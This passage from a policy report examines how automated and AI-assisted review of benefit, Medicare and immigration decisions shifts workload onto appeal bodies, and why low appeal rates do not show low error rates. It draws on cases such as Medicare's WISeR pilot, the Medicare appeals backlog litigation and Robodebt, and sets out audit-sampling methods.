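The companies also have a financial reason to keep the review short. CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from their refusals, so an approval earns them nothing. A company with poor quality scores, which depend partly on accuracy, loses only 5 to 10% of its payment. CMS points to stronger deterrents. Companies earn nothing from a refusal overturned on appeal, though this rule has an effect only if patients or doctors appeal. They must also process resubmitted requests at their own expense, and CMS can expel companies that are often wrong.

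There is some evidence that clinicians change results. In Texas, about 62% of requests win approval on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review at the company Cohere Health, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. By those figures, physicians approved more than half of the requests that had not passed at first, which suggests their review was not a formality. But some of the rise may come from doctors sending better paperwork, and the figures don't show whether the remaining 16% deserved refusal.

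In Washington state, by contrast, the review company Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in the period EFF examined. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* says a board-certified physician reviews every refusal. But hospitals told the state's hospital association that refusals were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons, according to Senator Cantwell's office. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Doctors in the two states may send different kinds of requests, so the difference in refusal rates does not prove that Virtix's review was worse. But a reviewer with time to judge a case can normally explain the result, so the blank letters suggest that at least part of the work was not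 being done.

Other failures in the programme were easier to see because they caused delays. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours. At Genzeon, in New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for as long as 23 days. One request elsewhere in the records went unanswered for 83 days. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready, but doctors in Ohio still complained of waits of several weeks. Genzeon said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog, and Zyter, in Arizona, blamed a rushed start for its failure to send letters.

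Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. CMS is also considering adding services, and a June 2025 planning document listed cancer treatment and air ambulances as possibilities. In those services, a clinician could not take several days over a hard case. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), EFF questioned in an October analysis whether the reviewers have enough time, and enough authority to override the software.

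It is also unclear who makes the decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the programme effectively gives the companies authority to decide certain claims. But an engineer quoted by Think Global Health said CMS employees were making the final decisions. When the outlet approached the companies, Cohere referred its questions to CMS, and the head of Humata Health, which covers Oklahoma, said CMS was better placed to discuss refusal rates.

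### Who is responsible for a hurried approval

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe a similar confusion in companies where AI agents write software and a person must approve each change. They separate authority from capacity, which people usually assume go together. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the one who makes it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what the decision rests on and how it might be wrong. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both.

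They argue that reviewers can understand what they sign when utilisation is 1 or lower. Beyond some threshold above 1, reviewers have too little time per decision to understand it, and approval becomes a formality.

According to Romanchuk and Bondar, adding automated checks does not help and may make matters worse. A reviewer short of time looks at whatever is quickest to read, usually a row of passed tests, and spends less time on the change itself. The organisation's records then contain the same approval whether she studied the change or only glanced at the test results. Michigan's unemployment agency likewise credited an examiner with fraud findings that the software seemed to have made.

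Romanchuk and Bondar's argument follows from its definitions. They offer schematic examples instead of data, and do not estimate the threshold at which they say review abruptly fails. An abrupt failure also fits poorly with the patent studies, where examiners who lost half their hours became more lenient but still refused many applications. Review probably worsens gradually over a wide range before it becomes worthless, so an agency that waits for a sudden collapse could miss years of decline.

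"Nobody" is also too strong for most public agencies. Someone decided to send 20,000 Robodebt letters a week, and that person could have found out how many officers were available to handle the replies. Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion depends on each decision being approved separately, with nobody in charge of the batch, and one of their remedies is to make one person responsible for the whole batch. That person could check a sample instead of reading every case, and refuse to release the rest until the sample was good enough.

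This also treats the reviewers more fairly. Naito cites Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she could not really control. A caseworker with two minutes per file is in that position if the agency defends a wrong decision by pointing to her signature.

### Conditions for effective review

Ghanem argues that a person's independence from the software wears away with use, so an organisation has to protect it. From the experiments he cites and the duties he assigns to people, he arrives at conditions that translate to a benefits office roughly as follows:

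- The reviewer forms her own judgment before she sees the software's answer. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, this kind of design reduced over-reliance.
- She has the information, competence and time to judge the case, and real authority to change the result.
- She meets errors often enough to stay alert, if necessary because the agency plants some.
- She regularly decides cases without the software, so that she keeps the skill.
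- She does not answer to the people who built the system.

Most of these take time. A reviewer who judges the case before seeing the software's answer saves almost no time on judgment, because she has already done that work herself. An agency that promises both independent review and large savings in review time therefore has to explain where the savings come from. They might come from giving reviewers better information. In the drug-patent study, losing hours did less damage when the examiner might have had the European office's search report available. A payroll record already attached to a benefits file could help in the same way.

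Reviewing fewer cases might also help. Ghanem does not want a person to approve every action, since that would encourage the inattention he is trying to prevent. For security software, he proposes that an accountable person set limits in advance. Within those limits, the software could take easily reversible actions on its own, subject to a later audit. How much it may do alone depends on how serious an error would be, how easily someone could reverse the error, how urgent the action is, how easily a mechanical check can verify the action, and whether anyone is trying to deceive the system.

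By these tests, software could safely close a flag in the claimant's favour when payroll records show that she works in the UK. It could not safely decide that someone intended to commit fraud, because no mechanical check can establish intent. Stopping a payment is also hard to reverse fully, because paying the money later does not undo an eviction.

### When a quick check is enough

Agencies can reply, often correctly, that many cases are simple and that nobody needs 80 minutes to see that a date of birth is wrong. HMRC's temporary staff managed the simplified payroll check on Child Benefit claims because they had one clear question and a record they could use to answer it.

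The patent research also supports the reply. Frakes and Wasserman found that promotion had no effect on patents for a drug's active ingredient. The chemical structure defines the invention precisely, so examiners can search for earlier versions more easily than they can decide whether a new dosage was obvious. Losing a few hours did little harm there, but the same loss weakened decisions on secondary patents. An office that looked only at the average across both kinds would underestimate the damage to the harder decisions.

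Naito disputes the argument that hurried review does not matter if the software makes fewer mistakes than people did, because the number of errors can rise even as the rate falls. If the error rate drops from 5% to 2% while cases rise from 100 a day to 300, wrong decisions go from five a day to six. A full comparison would also have to count the errors the agency no longer makes, such as overpayments that would have gone unnoticed. Even then, a low error rate in the software is no evidence that the person checking it adds anything.

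An agency could test whether quick review is enough by copying the best features of the patent studies. It would randomly assign cases of one type to quick or full review. Other staff would then decide all of them again, with full time and without seeing the first result. If the two groups had about the same share of wrong decisions, quick review would be adequate for that type of case. The test should include cases that the software labelled simple, because the label may be wrong.

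The test would need about 600 cases in each group to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 2% by the usual statistical standards. Deciding all 1,200 cases again at 80 minutes each would take 1,600 hours, so two of the twenty reviewers could finish in 100 working days.

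## Tribunals and courts that inherit the extra cases

An agency that speeds up its first decisions also refuses people sooner, and some of them appeal. The appeals go to a body that had no part in the change. A legislature or another department usually sets that body's budget and number of judges, so it cannot hire more judges on its own when appeals rise.

Suppose an agency decides 2,000 asylum claims a month and refuses 40% of them, and 75% of the refused applicants appeal. The tribunal receives 600 appeals a month and can decide 650. The agency then doubles its output for a year to clear 24,000 old claims. Appeals rise to 1,200 a month, and by the end of the year the tribunal has a backlog of 6,600. Most people in the old queue are better off, because the agency has accepted 14,400 of them. But once appeals return to 600 a month, the tribunal can clear only 50 backlogged cases a month,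 so it needs 11 years to catch up.

If the agency had also started refusing 60% of claims, the tribunal would have recorded 1,800 appeals a month, triple the number before the agency sped up. The extra speed alone would only have doubled appeals, and the higher refusal rate would account for the rest of the increase.

### Medicare: auditors on commission, judges on a flat budget

The best-measured example of such a transfer comes from Medicare. The extra cases came from auditing on a large scale, not from AI.

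CMS, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), had a national recovery audit programme fully running by 2010. Private auditors look for mistakes in Medicare claims paid up to three years earlier, and Congress required CMS to pay them a share of the overpayments they recover. The auditors often decided that a hospital could safely have treated a patient without admitting her. In *American Hospital Association v. Burwell*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, Tatel (2016) cites the government's figure of $3.65 billion in corrected overpayments for fiscal year 2013.

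A hospital that disagrees with an auditor first gets two reviews from CMS contractors. It can then appeal to an administrative law judge in the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, which is part of HHS but separate from CMS and gets its own budget from Congress. By law, the judge should decide within 90 days. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016), appeals reaching the judges rose by 936% between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, while their office's budget rose by 16%, to $82.4 million. The office received none of the money the auditors recovered, and in 2013 its budget was less than 2% of that amount.

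The table combines yearly figures from HHS's *Medicare Appeals Dashboard FY 2018 Q3* (2018), *Medicare Appeals Dashboard FY 2019 Q4* (2020) and *Medicare Appeals Dashboard* (2022) with average waits published by HHS. US fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Appeals arriving | Of these, from recovery audits | Decided by the judges' office | Removed in other ways | Pending at year end | Average wait (days) |
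|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 117,068 | 30,331 | 61,528 | 0 | 75,922 | 135 |
| 2013 | 384,151 | 193,159 | 79,377 | 0 | 380,696 | 221 |
| 2014 | 474,063 | 239,383 | 87,337 | 0 | 767,422 | 415 |
| 2015 | 240,360 | 47,929 | 78,881 | 42,483 | 886,418 | 662 |
| 2016 | 184,240 | 35,527 | 87,123 | 308,005 | 675,530 | 877 |
| 2017 | 112,933 | 13,782 | 82,240 | 127,540 | 578,683 | 1,109 |
| 2018 | 62,762 | 774 | 92,113 | 132,134 | 417,198 | 1,194 |
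| 2019 | 43,887 | 485 | 119,848 | 48,720 | 292,517 | 1,372 |
| 2020 | 29,729 | 1,202 | 136,699 | 20,284 | 165,263 | 1,430 |
| 2021 | 31,400 | 1,287 | 117,127 | 19,474 | 60,062 | 1,260 |

In a primer on the appeals process, HHS put the judges' capacity in 2013 at 65,000 appeals, so utilisation that year was about 5.9. Each judge was already resolving more than twice as many appeals a year as in 2009. In December 2013 the chief judge told hospitals that the office had stopped assigning their new appeals to judges and would not resume for at least two years. The office gave priority to patients' own appeals.

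Recovery audits accounted for 59% of the increase in arrivals between 2012 and 2014. Even without them, the 234,680 other appeals that arrived in 2014 were more than three times the office's capacity. HHS blamed the growing number of Medicare patients, changes to payment rules and a rise in appeals from state health agencies. It also thought some companies appealed every refusal because filing was free. Five of the more than 20,000 appellants in 2015 filed over 40% of the appeals.

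The average wait kept rising for five years after the backlog peaked, probably because the judges were working through older and older cases. By 2020 the backlog had fallen by 81% but the average wait had more than doubled, so the average wait was a misleading measure of progress.

### The hospitals' lawsuit

The American Hospital Association and three hospital groups sued HHS in May 2014 to make it meet the deadlines. HHS takes disputed money back after the second review, so a hospital that eventually wins goes without the money until the judge rules. The three hospital groups, which depended heavily on Medicare, said the delays made it hard to do things such as replace intensive-care beds. According to an advocacy group's figures cited in *American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), 249 rehabilitation hospitals had $135 million tied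 up in appeals in March 2015, and such hospitals won 80% of their appeals.

Judge James Boasberg of the district court dismissed the case, preferring to leave the matter to HHS and Congress, but the appeals court reversed him in February 2016. Judge Tatel described HHS as "caught between two congressionally assigned tasks", because the audits Congress had ordered made it impossible to meet the deadlines Congress had set. But the deadlines were mandatory, while HHS had wide discretion over the size of the audit programme. Tatel expected that an order to meet the deadlines would probably force HHS to cut the audits drastically unless Congress acted.

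HHS asked for a pause in the case until September 2017 and listed measures that it said would halve the 2020 backlog compared with doing nothing. Boasberg refused because HHS's own projections showed the backlog still growing. Later in 2016 he ordered HHS to eliminate the backlog in stages by the end of 2020. In 2017 the appeals court threw out that order as well and told Boasberg to decide whether HHS was able to comply before ordering it to do so.

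In March 2018, Congress provided $182.3 million for appeals. HHS projected that the money would more than double the judges' capacity and clear the backlog during fiscal year 2022. In *American Hospital Association v. Azar*, Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then issued an order based on that projection. It required HHS to cut the 426,594 pending appeals by 19% by the end of fiscal year 2019, 49% by the end of 2020 and 75% by the end of 2021, and to eliminate the backlog by the end of 2022. He let HHS choose its methods.

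HHS beat the first three targets, with cuts of 31%, 61% and 86%. In October 2022 the judge set a new target of a 98% cut by the end of March 2023. The American Hospital Association and HHS's *Joint Status Report* (2023) puts the result at 663 appeals more than 90 days old, 15 of them from recovery audits. HHS asked the court to end the order, and the hospitals took no position. In the first three quarters of fiscal year 2026 the average wait was 69 days.

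### Which measures cleared the queue

According to HHS's yearly figures, about 1.29 million appeals left the queue between 2016 and 2021. The judges' office decided or dismissed 46% of them. Settlements ended 34%, and the office merged another 12% with other appeals. Most of the rest went back to CMS's reviewers.

Most of the early reduction in the backlog came from settlements. In 2016, hospital settlements removed 246,243 appeals, nearly three times as many as the judges' office decided. In 2014, CMS had offered hospitals 68% of the value of certain disputed stays if they withdrew all their eligible appeals. This was a good offer for a hospital with an even chance of winning, but a hospital that expected to win 80% of its appeals would give up money to get paid years sooner. The settlements also didn't determine whether the auditors had been right.

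Some other ideas had little effect. For example, HHS offered to decide a random sample of an appellant's claims and apply the result to all of them, but by August 2015 only one appellant, with 405 appeals, had accepted.

The new judges made a difference later, when decisions rose from 82,240 in 2017 to a peak of 136,699 in 2020. But over the three years from 2019, the office decided about 112,000 fewer appeals than HHS had forecast in its *Medicare Appeals Workload Projections* (2018). HHS still beat the court's targets, largely because about 130,000 fewer appeals arrived than it had forecast.

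The fall in new appeals was therefore the most important change. If appeals had kept arriving at the 2014 rate, 2.84 million would have come in from 2016 to 2021, more than twice as many as HHS removed. The fall began when CMS barred most reviews of short hospital stays and, in February 2014, stopped the auditors from asking hospitals for records as the auditors' contracts ran out. Appeals from recovery audits dropped by 191,000 the next year, 82% of the total drop.

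Fewer audits also meant fewer recovered overpayments. HHS noted that appeals had overturned only 7% of the overpayments the auditors identified in 2012, although many hospitals may not have contested wrong findings. To reduce other appeals, CMS began requiring advance approval for some treatments and equipment, which HHS expected to prevent 269,000 appeals by the end of 2020. Advance approval settles the dispute before a hospital or supplier spends money, but it can make patients wait, as doctors in Ohio complained it did under WISeR.

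The backlog also spread to the next level of appeal. People who lose before a judge can go to the Medicare Appeals Council, which in 2015 received 8,162 appeals and decided 2,323. About a tenth of the judges' decisions went there, and HHS expected appeals to the council to grow in proportion if the judges decided cases faster. A hospital that didn't want to keep waiting for a judge could go straight to the council, but it would almost certainly lose its chance of a hearing.

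### Canada's Federal Court

In Medicare, a single cabinet secretary oversaw both the audits and the judges. Canada's Federal Court has even less influence over how many cases it receives, because it belongs to a separate branch of government from the department that refuses visas. People refused by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) or by the Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides asylum claims, can ask the court for judicial review. The court does not grant visas, but if it finds for the applicant, the file can go back to immigration officials.

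Canada's Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to Moving2Canada (2026), which cites the Canadian Press. Law360 Canada's *Federal Court notes ‘historic backlog’ in update to immigration case guidelines* reports the court's forecast that filings may exceed 30,000 in 2026, about five times the average for 2014 to 2019. That puts the earlier average at roughly 6,000, so the pandemic did not make 2020 unusually low. The court received just over 6,600 cases in the first quarter of 2026, or 26,400 at a yearly rate, so filings would have to increase later in the year to exceed 30,000.

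Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to help sort and process visa applications. Some immigration lawyers partly blame this automation for the Federal Court's backlog, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026). Automation could add cases because officers who finish more files a day also issue more refusals. If officers spend less time on each file, they may also give thinner reasons for refusals, which could lead more people to challenge them in court.

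Several kinds of case have grown for other reasons. The court told CTV News that more people are suing to force the government to make a decision. They are waiting because IRCC is slow, so faster processing should reduce their number, unless the software is sorting some applications into a slow pile. Policy also causes some of the waiting. Government of Canada's *CIMM* (2025), a data package for a parliamentary committee, shows 913,800 applications for permanent residence in hand at the end of September 2025, against a target of 395,000 admissions for the year. Software cannot shorten that queue while the target stays the same.

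Enforcement has added urgent cases. *Canada's Courts Buckle Under a Record Tide of Migration Cases* (Cooper, 2026) reports that motions to stop a deportation rose 54% in a year. Earlier arrivals matter too. The Audit's *Plugging Annoying Immigration Leaks* cites Statistics Canada's count of 504,767 asylum claimants, protected people and related groups in late 2025, up 17% from a year earlier even though new claims were falling. The court's non-immigration filings also rose 158% in 2025, according to its acting chief justice's office, and visa software can hardly explain that increase.

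The court also identified refused work, travel and study permits as a source of growth. Automation may have contributed to this growth, but so may stricter policy or more applicants. Moving2Canada concludes that there is too little evidence to show a significant change in the quality of decisions. IRCC could help settle the matter by publishing each visa office's refusals and contest rates, and the date it began using the software. If contest rates rose only after offices adopted the software, the lawyers would have a strong argument.

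In September 2024, the Federal Court announced a pilot that lets judges decide cases about refused student visas without a hearing, according to Global News' *Federal Court*. The court has also amended its guidelines to reduce requests for more time, but its registry can still take up to eight weeks to process a new file. The Federal Courts have a budget of $84.7 million a year and have warned that funding pressures may reduce their ability to maintain essential operations, according to Western Standard's *Immigration cases overwhelm federal courts*.

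A long wait can make winning a case useless. A student who wins after her course has started may get only a new decision from IRCC, and then has to apply to start in another year.

### Asylum appeals in the UK

The UK shifted an asylum backlog from the Home Office toward the tribunals with very little automation. In 2023 the Home Office set out to clear claims made before 28 June 2022. It hired more caseworkers and replaced some interviews with questionnaires. People it refused could appeal to a chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, which the Ministry of Justice funds. The queue there grew sharply over the next two years.

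Extra staff and shorter procedures explain most of the added speed. Refusals also became more common, partly because a 2022 law set a stricter test for people who claimed asylum from 28 June that year. The Home Office has since tested AI tools that summarise interviews for caseworkers. If these tools help caseworkers decide more claims, the tribunal will receive more appeals unless a smaller share of claims is refused or a smaller share of refused applicants appeal.

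Most people waiting for an asylum appeal are not allowed to work, and they cannot make long-term plans because they may have to leave the country. The Home Office houses those who would otherwise be destitute, so it pays for delays at a tribunal it does not run. Late decisions by judges also cost CMS money, though not much. It estimated that they added $17.8 million to the interest it owed hospitals and other providers between 2010 and 2015. IRCC has no comparable cost when it refuses someone abroad, so it has less financial reason to care how long the court takes.

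### Errors that repeat until a ruling

While an appeal waits, the agency usually keeps applying the disputed rule. If the rule wrongly refuses 500 people a month, it will have refused 1,500 people by the time of the ruling if the ruling takes three months, and 15,000 if it takes 30. Some of those people also appeal, which lengthens the queue and delays the ruling further.

GAO found a particularly wasteful version of this in Medicare. A patient who rents oxygen equipment generates a claim every month. If a contractor refuses the first claim, it refuses the later ones too, and the supplier has to appeal each one separately. At the average wait of 877 days in 2016, a supplier could receive about 29 monthly refusals before a judge ruled on the first. Winning that appeal did not generally settle the others. Two contractors had devised ways to handle such appeals together, and one applied a successful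 first review to the related claims it still held. HHS officials accepted they could address the problem through regulations, but preferred to ask Congress for a new power.

HHS also could not easily find out which of its rules kept failing on appeal, because its main database did not record why the judges reversed refusals.

A tribunal can shorten the delay by hearing one typical case ahead of older ones. This helps other people only if the agency applies the ruling to them, which DHS did not do in Robodebt.

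## Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Tribunals see only the decisions that people contest, and agencies often treat the small number of contested cases as evidence that the rest are sound. In January 2017, when newspapers were reporting many complaints about Robodebt, Australia's social services minister, Christian Porter, said on the radio that the department had received 276 complaints about 169,000 letters, a rate of 0.16%. According to SBS News' *Minister defends 'polite' debt letters*, he thought the system was "working incredibly well" and declined to say how many people were challenging their letters.

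People usually know whether they worked in a given month, and they have a reason to object when an agency demands money they don't owe. If complaining is easy and most people who receive a wrong decision complain, a low complaint rate is good evidence that errors are rare.

Porter gave a complaint rate of 0.16% but not the share of wronged people who complain, and the error rate can't be calculated without it. If half of them complain, 0.32% of decisions are wrong. If only one in a hundred does, 16% are wrong.

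DHS, which ran the scheme, had other figures that pointed to a much higher error rate. *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that until April 2017 about 16% of debts were reduced or removed after the person contacted the department. The proportion later fell to about 8%, which the Ombudsman's office credited to improvements by DHS. Neither figure includes wrong debts raised against people who never contacted the department.

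Porter's choice to count letters instead of debts made little difference to the complaint rate. A critic quoted in Tasmanian Times said the Senate had heard of 133,282 debts from July to December 2016, and 276 complaints would be 0.2% of those. The Ombudsman's office received another 331 complaints between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017). Including these, the rate is still less than 0.5%.

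### Who does not complain

Some people learn of a decision too late or cannot deal with it in time. Among the complainants Glenn describes, Ms B was overseas when DHS sent its letters to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Ms G received a debt notice a few days before giving birth. Her baby was ill, and by the time she could deal with the debt five weeks later, DHS had passed it to debt collectors. Officers eventually cut each debt by about four-fifths.

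Others do not realise there is anything to dispute. Mr S, a casual security guard, accepted the tax office's annual total online because it was correct, without knowing the system would average it. DHS reduced his debt from $3,777.43 to zero after he asked for a reassessment.

People also give up partway. Ms C, who was having suicidal thoughts, stopped dealing with Centrelink for a time, and DHS did not treat her email to the minister as a complaint. Ms D persisted, although she could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She had payslips, a diary of her hours and a tax return. She asked for a reassessment online and said she was told by text message at 2am the next morning that the debt stood. She then took her payslips to an office and asked for another review, and an officer cut the debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21. If she had stopped after the text message, DHS's records would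 have shown a failed challenge.

Glenn's office has found that people who are homeless, have a disability, or have poor literacy or English are more likely to have trouble reaching government services. DHS planned to have staff help vulnerable people, but it identified them mainly by flags designed for jobseekers, so someone whose troubles began after leaving benefits might not have a flag. Some people may also fear that a challenge will lead the agency to look into the rest of their claim, though that is harder to document.

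Many people don't know their rights. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, cites KFF's 2023 survey of insured adults. Only one in ten of those who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. 40% believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

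An overloaded agency also records challenges to a smaller share of its decisions. Suppose it issues 100,000 decisions a year, people try to contest 3% of them, and staff can register 3,000 challenges. All of them are registered, so the recorded contest rate is 3%. If automation raises the number of decisions to 300,000, people will try to contest 9,000, but staff can still register only 3,000. The recorded rate falls to 1% because staff cannot register the other 6,000 challenges.

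### From 1.6% to 99.6%

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, people contest 2% of them, and reviewers overturn 80% of those. If the reviewers are right, 1,600 of the contested decisions were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 98,000, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.6%, if all of those are correct, to 99.6%, if all of them are wrong.

In general, if c is the contest rate and v the overturn rate, the error rate lies between

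c × v and c × v + (1 − c).

The width of the range is 1 − c, so it depends only on the share of people who contest. A higher overturn rate raises both ends by the same amount. Neither extreme is likely, but an agency cannot tell from appeal figures alone where in the range it falls.

The range is also very wide in real programmes. Most of the recent data comes from American health insurance, particularly Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Patients or doctors can appeal a refusal to approve treatment, first to the insurer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial refusals that year. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines refusals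 of nursing care after a hospital stay.

The table also includes refusals in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, and refusals to pay for care already given under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace.

| Refusals | Period | Contested | Overturned, fully or partly | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior approval | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3–97.8% |
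| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities | June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1–99.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport | 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2–85.6% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment | 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0–99.5% |
| Marketplace plans, payment claims | 2024 | 0.3% | about a third | 0.1–99.8% |

### Why contested cases are not typical

The 80% overturn rate on Medicare Advantage appeals does not mean that 80% of all refusals are wrong, because people choose which refusals to contest. They are more likely to appeal when they have good evidence, a lot at stake or a doctor willing to help. The refusals they leave alone probably include a higher share of correct ones, but also the errors made about people who could not respond.

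The two traditional Medicare programmes in the table show how misleading a contest rate can be. People contested refusals of ambulance transport 13 times as often as refusals of medical equipment, but their challenges succeeded less than half as often. An agency that relied on contest rates would look for errors in the ambulance decisions. The equipment refusals may have been worse, or perhaps only people with very strong cases contested them.

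An overturned decision is not always an error either. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later, in which case the insurer was right to refuse based on the file it had. The overturn rate also depends on who reviews the challenge. In Medicare Advantage, any refusal the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent body, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully the first time.

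KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in marketplace plans. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer with a 0% overturn rate may not have received any.

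### Checking decisions that nobody contested

An agency can narrow the range of possible error rates by deciding a random sample of uncontested cases again. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), HHS OIG sampled refusals of treatment by 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had contested them. Coding experts compared 247 refusals with Medicare's rules, and doctors read the medical records when the question was whether the patient needed the treatment. The auditors counted a treatment as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

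The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the refusals were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. KFF's figures for all of 2019 show that 7.5% of refusals were contested and more than 80% of those were overturned. Those figures are consistent with any error rate from about 6% to 98%. The audit narrowed that range to about ten percentage points by checking fewer than 250 files.

About 87% of the insurers' refusals were right. Within three months, insurers had reversed only 2.8% of all refusals as wrong, mostly after a challenge, so about four in five of the wrong refusals still stood. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that anyone contested, but most were never contested. One insurer refused a $150 chest scan to a 64-year-old with chest pain because the patient had not had an X-ray first. The auditors' doctors said the scan was needed to rule out a life-threatening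 aneurysm, but the refusal still stood when the auditors collected the file.

Whether a refusal was wrong depends on the standard used. Many of the refusals followed the insurers' own clinical criteria, and CMS, which oversees the insurers, allows such criteria if they do not contradict Medicare's rules. CMS's guidance was too vague for the auditors to say which refusals it would have accepted.

People contested about 7% of the fraud findings that Michigan's unemployment agency made from 2013 to 2015, almost the same rate as at these insurers. When the state reviewed the findings nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them. At the insurers, about a tenth of all refusals were wrong and still in force after three months. The two reviews used different standards, but similar contest rates can occur with very different error rates.

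Some welfare programmes routinely check refusals. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the US workers' rights group NELP, describes a federal programme that measures how often states wrongly refuse unemployment benefits. From the programme's reports for 2013 to 2023, NELP calculates that between 9% and 19% of refusals were improper.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, has a broader error measure that also counts procedural mistakes. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports an error in 44.5% of the cases in which states refused, ended or suspended benefits in fiscal year 2023. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of those cases, which is the better figure to compare with the unemployment audits. In 2024 the broader rate was 43.81% nationally and ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according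 to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

### How many files an audit needs

The usual formula for the number of files is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is a first guess at the error rate, d is the margin of error the agency will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a guess of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0009, or 385 files.

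If the agency with 98,000 uncontested decisions checked 385 of them and found 39 wrong, its estimated error rate for uncontested decisions would be 10.1%, give or take 3 points. Adding the 1,600 decisions overturned after a challenge would put the overall error rate at 11.5%, with a range of 8.6% to 14.5%. Without the sample, the range would be 1.6% to 99.6%. At 80 minutes a file, the twenty reviewers in the earlier examples could check the sample in just over three days. Deciding all 98,000 cases again would take them more than three years.

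The sample size an audit needs hardly depends on the number of decisions, so an agency that goes from 100,000 decisions to a million still needs to review about 385 files. Audits are therefore one of the few kinds of human review that automation does not overwhelm. They can also support an agency's claim to be accurate. If reviewers find no errors in 385 files, the true error rate is probably below 0.8%.

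A small sample gives a rougher estimate. In a specimen report by the U.S. Department of Labor, a state that checks about 130 refusals of one type finds an error rate near 12%, with a margin of error of six percentage points. That is precise enough to show a problem, but not to tell whether the error rate has risen from 10% to 14% since the previous year.

A single average can also hide a much higher error rate in one group. Suppose that, among people with uncontested decisions, 60,000 replied to the agency's letters and 38,000 never did. If 2% of decisions are wrong in the first group and 23% in the second, the average is still about 10%. Glenn advised DHS to include people who had not responded in its sample, along with those who had used the website and those who had made contact in other ways. If each of these three groups had an error rate near 10%, DHS would have needed around 1,155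 files in total to estimate each group's rate to within about three percentage points.

The auditors also need information that the first decision lacked. Robodebt files often lacked the fortnightly pay records that could have disproved a debt, so an auditor who only reread the files, and accepted averaged income as DHS did, would have confirmed many wrong debts. *Supporting Statement Part B*, a federal document on the American unemployment audits, lists claimants, employers and third parties among those who supply information.

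### Clearer letters and the contest rate

Better notices should lead more people to respond. *Dear Centrelink*, BehaviourWorks Australia's critique of the Robodebt letters, describes another scheme in which simpler letters explained the reason for a request and showed some empathy. The share of people who sent in medical reports on time rose from 49% to 62%. This is only indirect evidence that clearer letters would lead more people to contest decisions, because it measures replies rather than appeals. But a reply before the decision may be more useful than an appeal, because it can prevent the error.

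In the 2023 SNAP checks, 18% of notices were inaccurate and 15% were not specific, clear or understandable. In 7% of cases the state sent no notice. A household that receives no notice may not know there is a decision to contest.

An agency's figures may look worse after it makes its appeal letters clearer, because more people may appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that were contested rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, which could mean that insurers made more bad refusals or that more patients and doctors learned to challenge them. A manager judged by the number of complaints has little reason to print the appeal deadline in larger type. If the agency also publishes an audited error rate, a rise in appeals after a clearer letter need not count against her.

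## Appeals written with AI, and reviewers assisted by AI

To contest a decision, people have to find out which rules apply, meet a deadline and make their case in writing. Generative AI can now do much of that work in minutes, so more people are likely to appeal, including some whom the agency has wronged and some who have no case.

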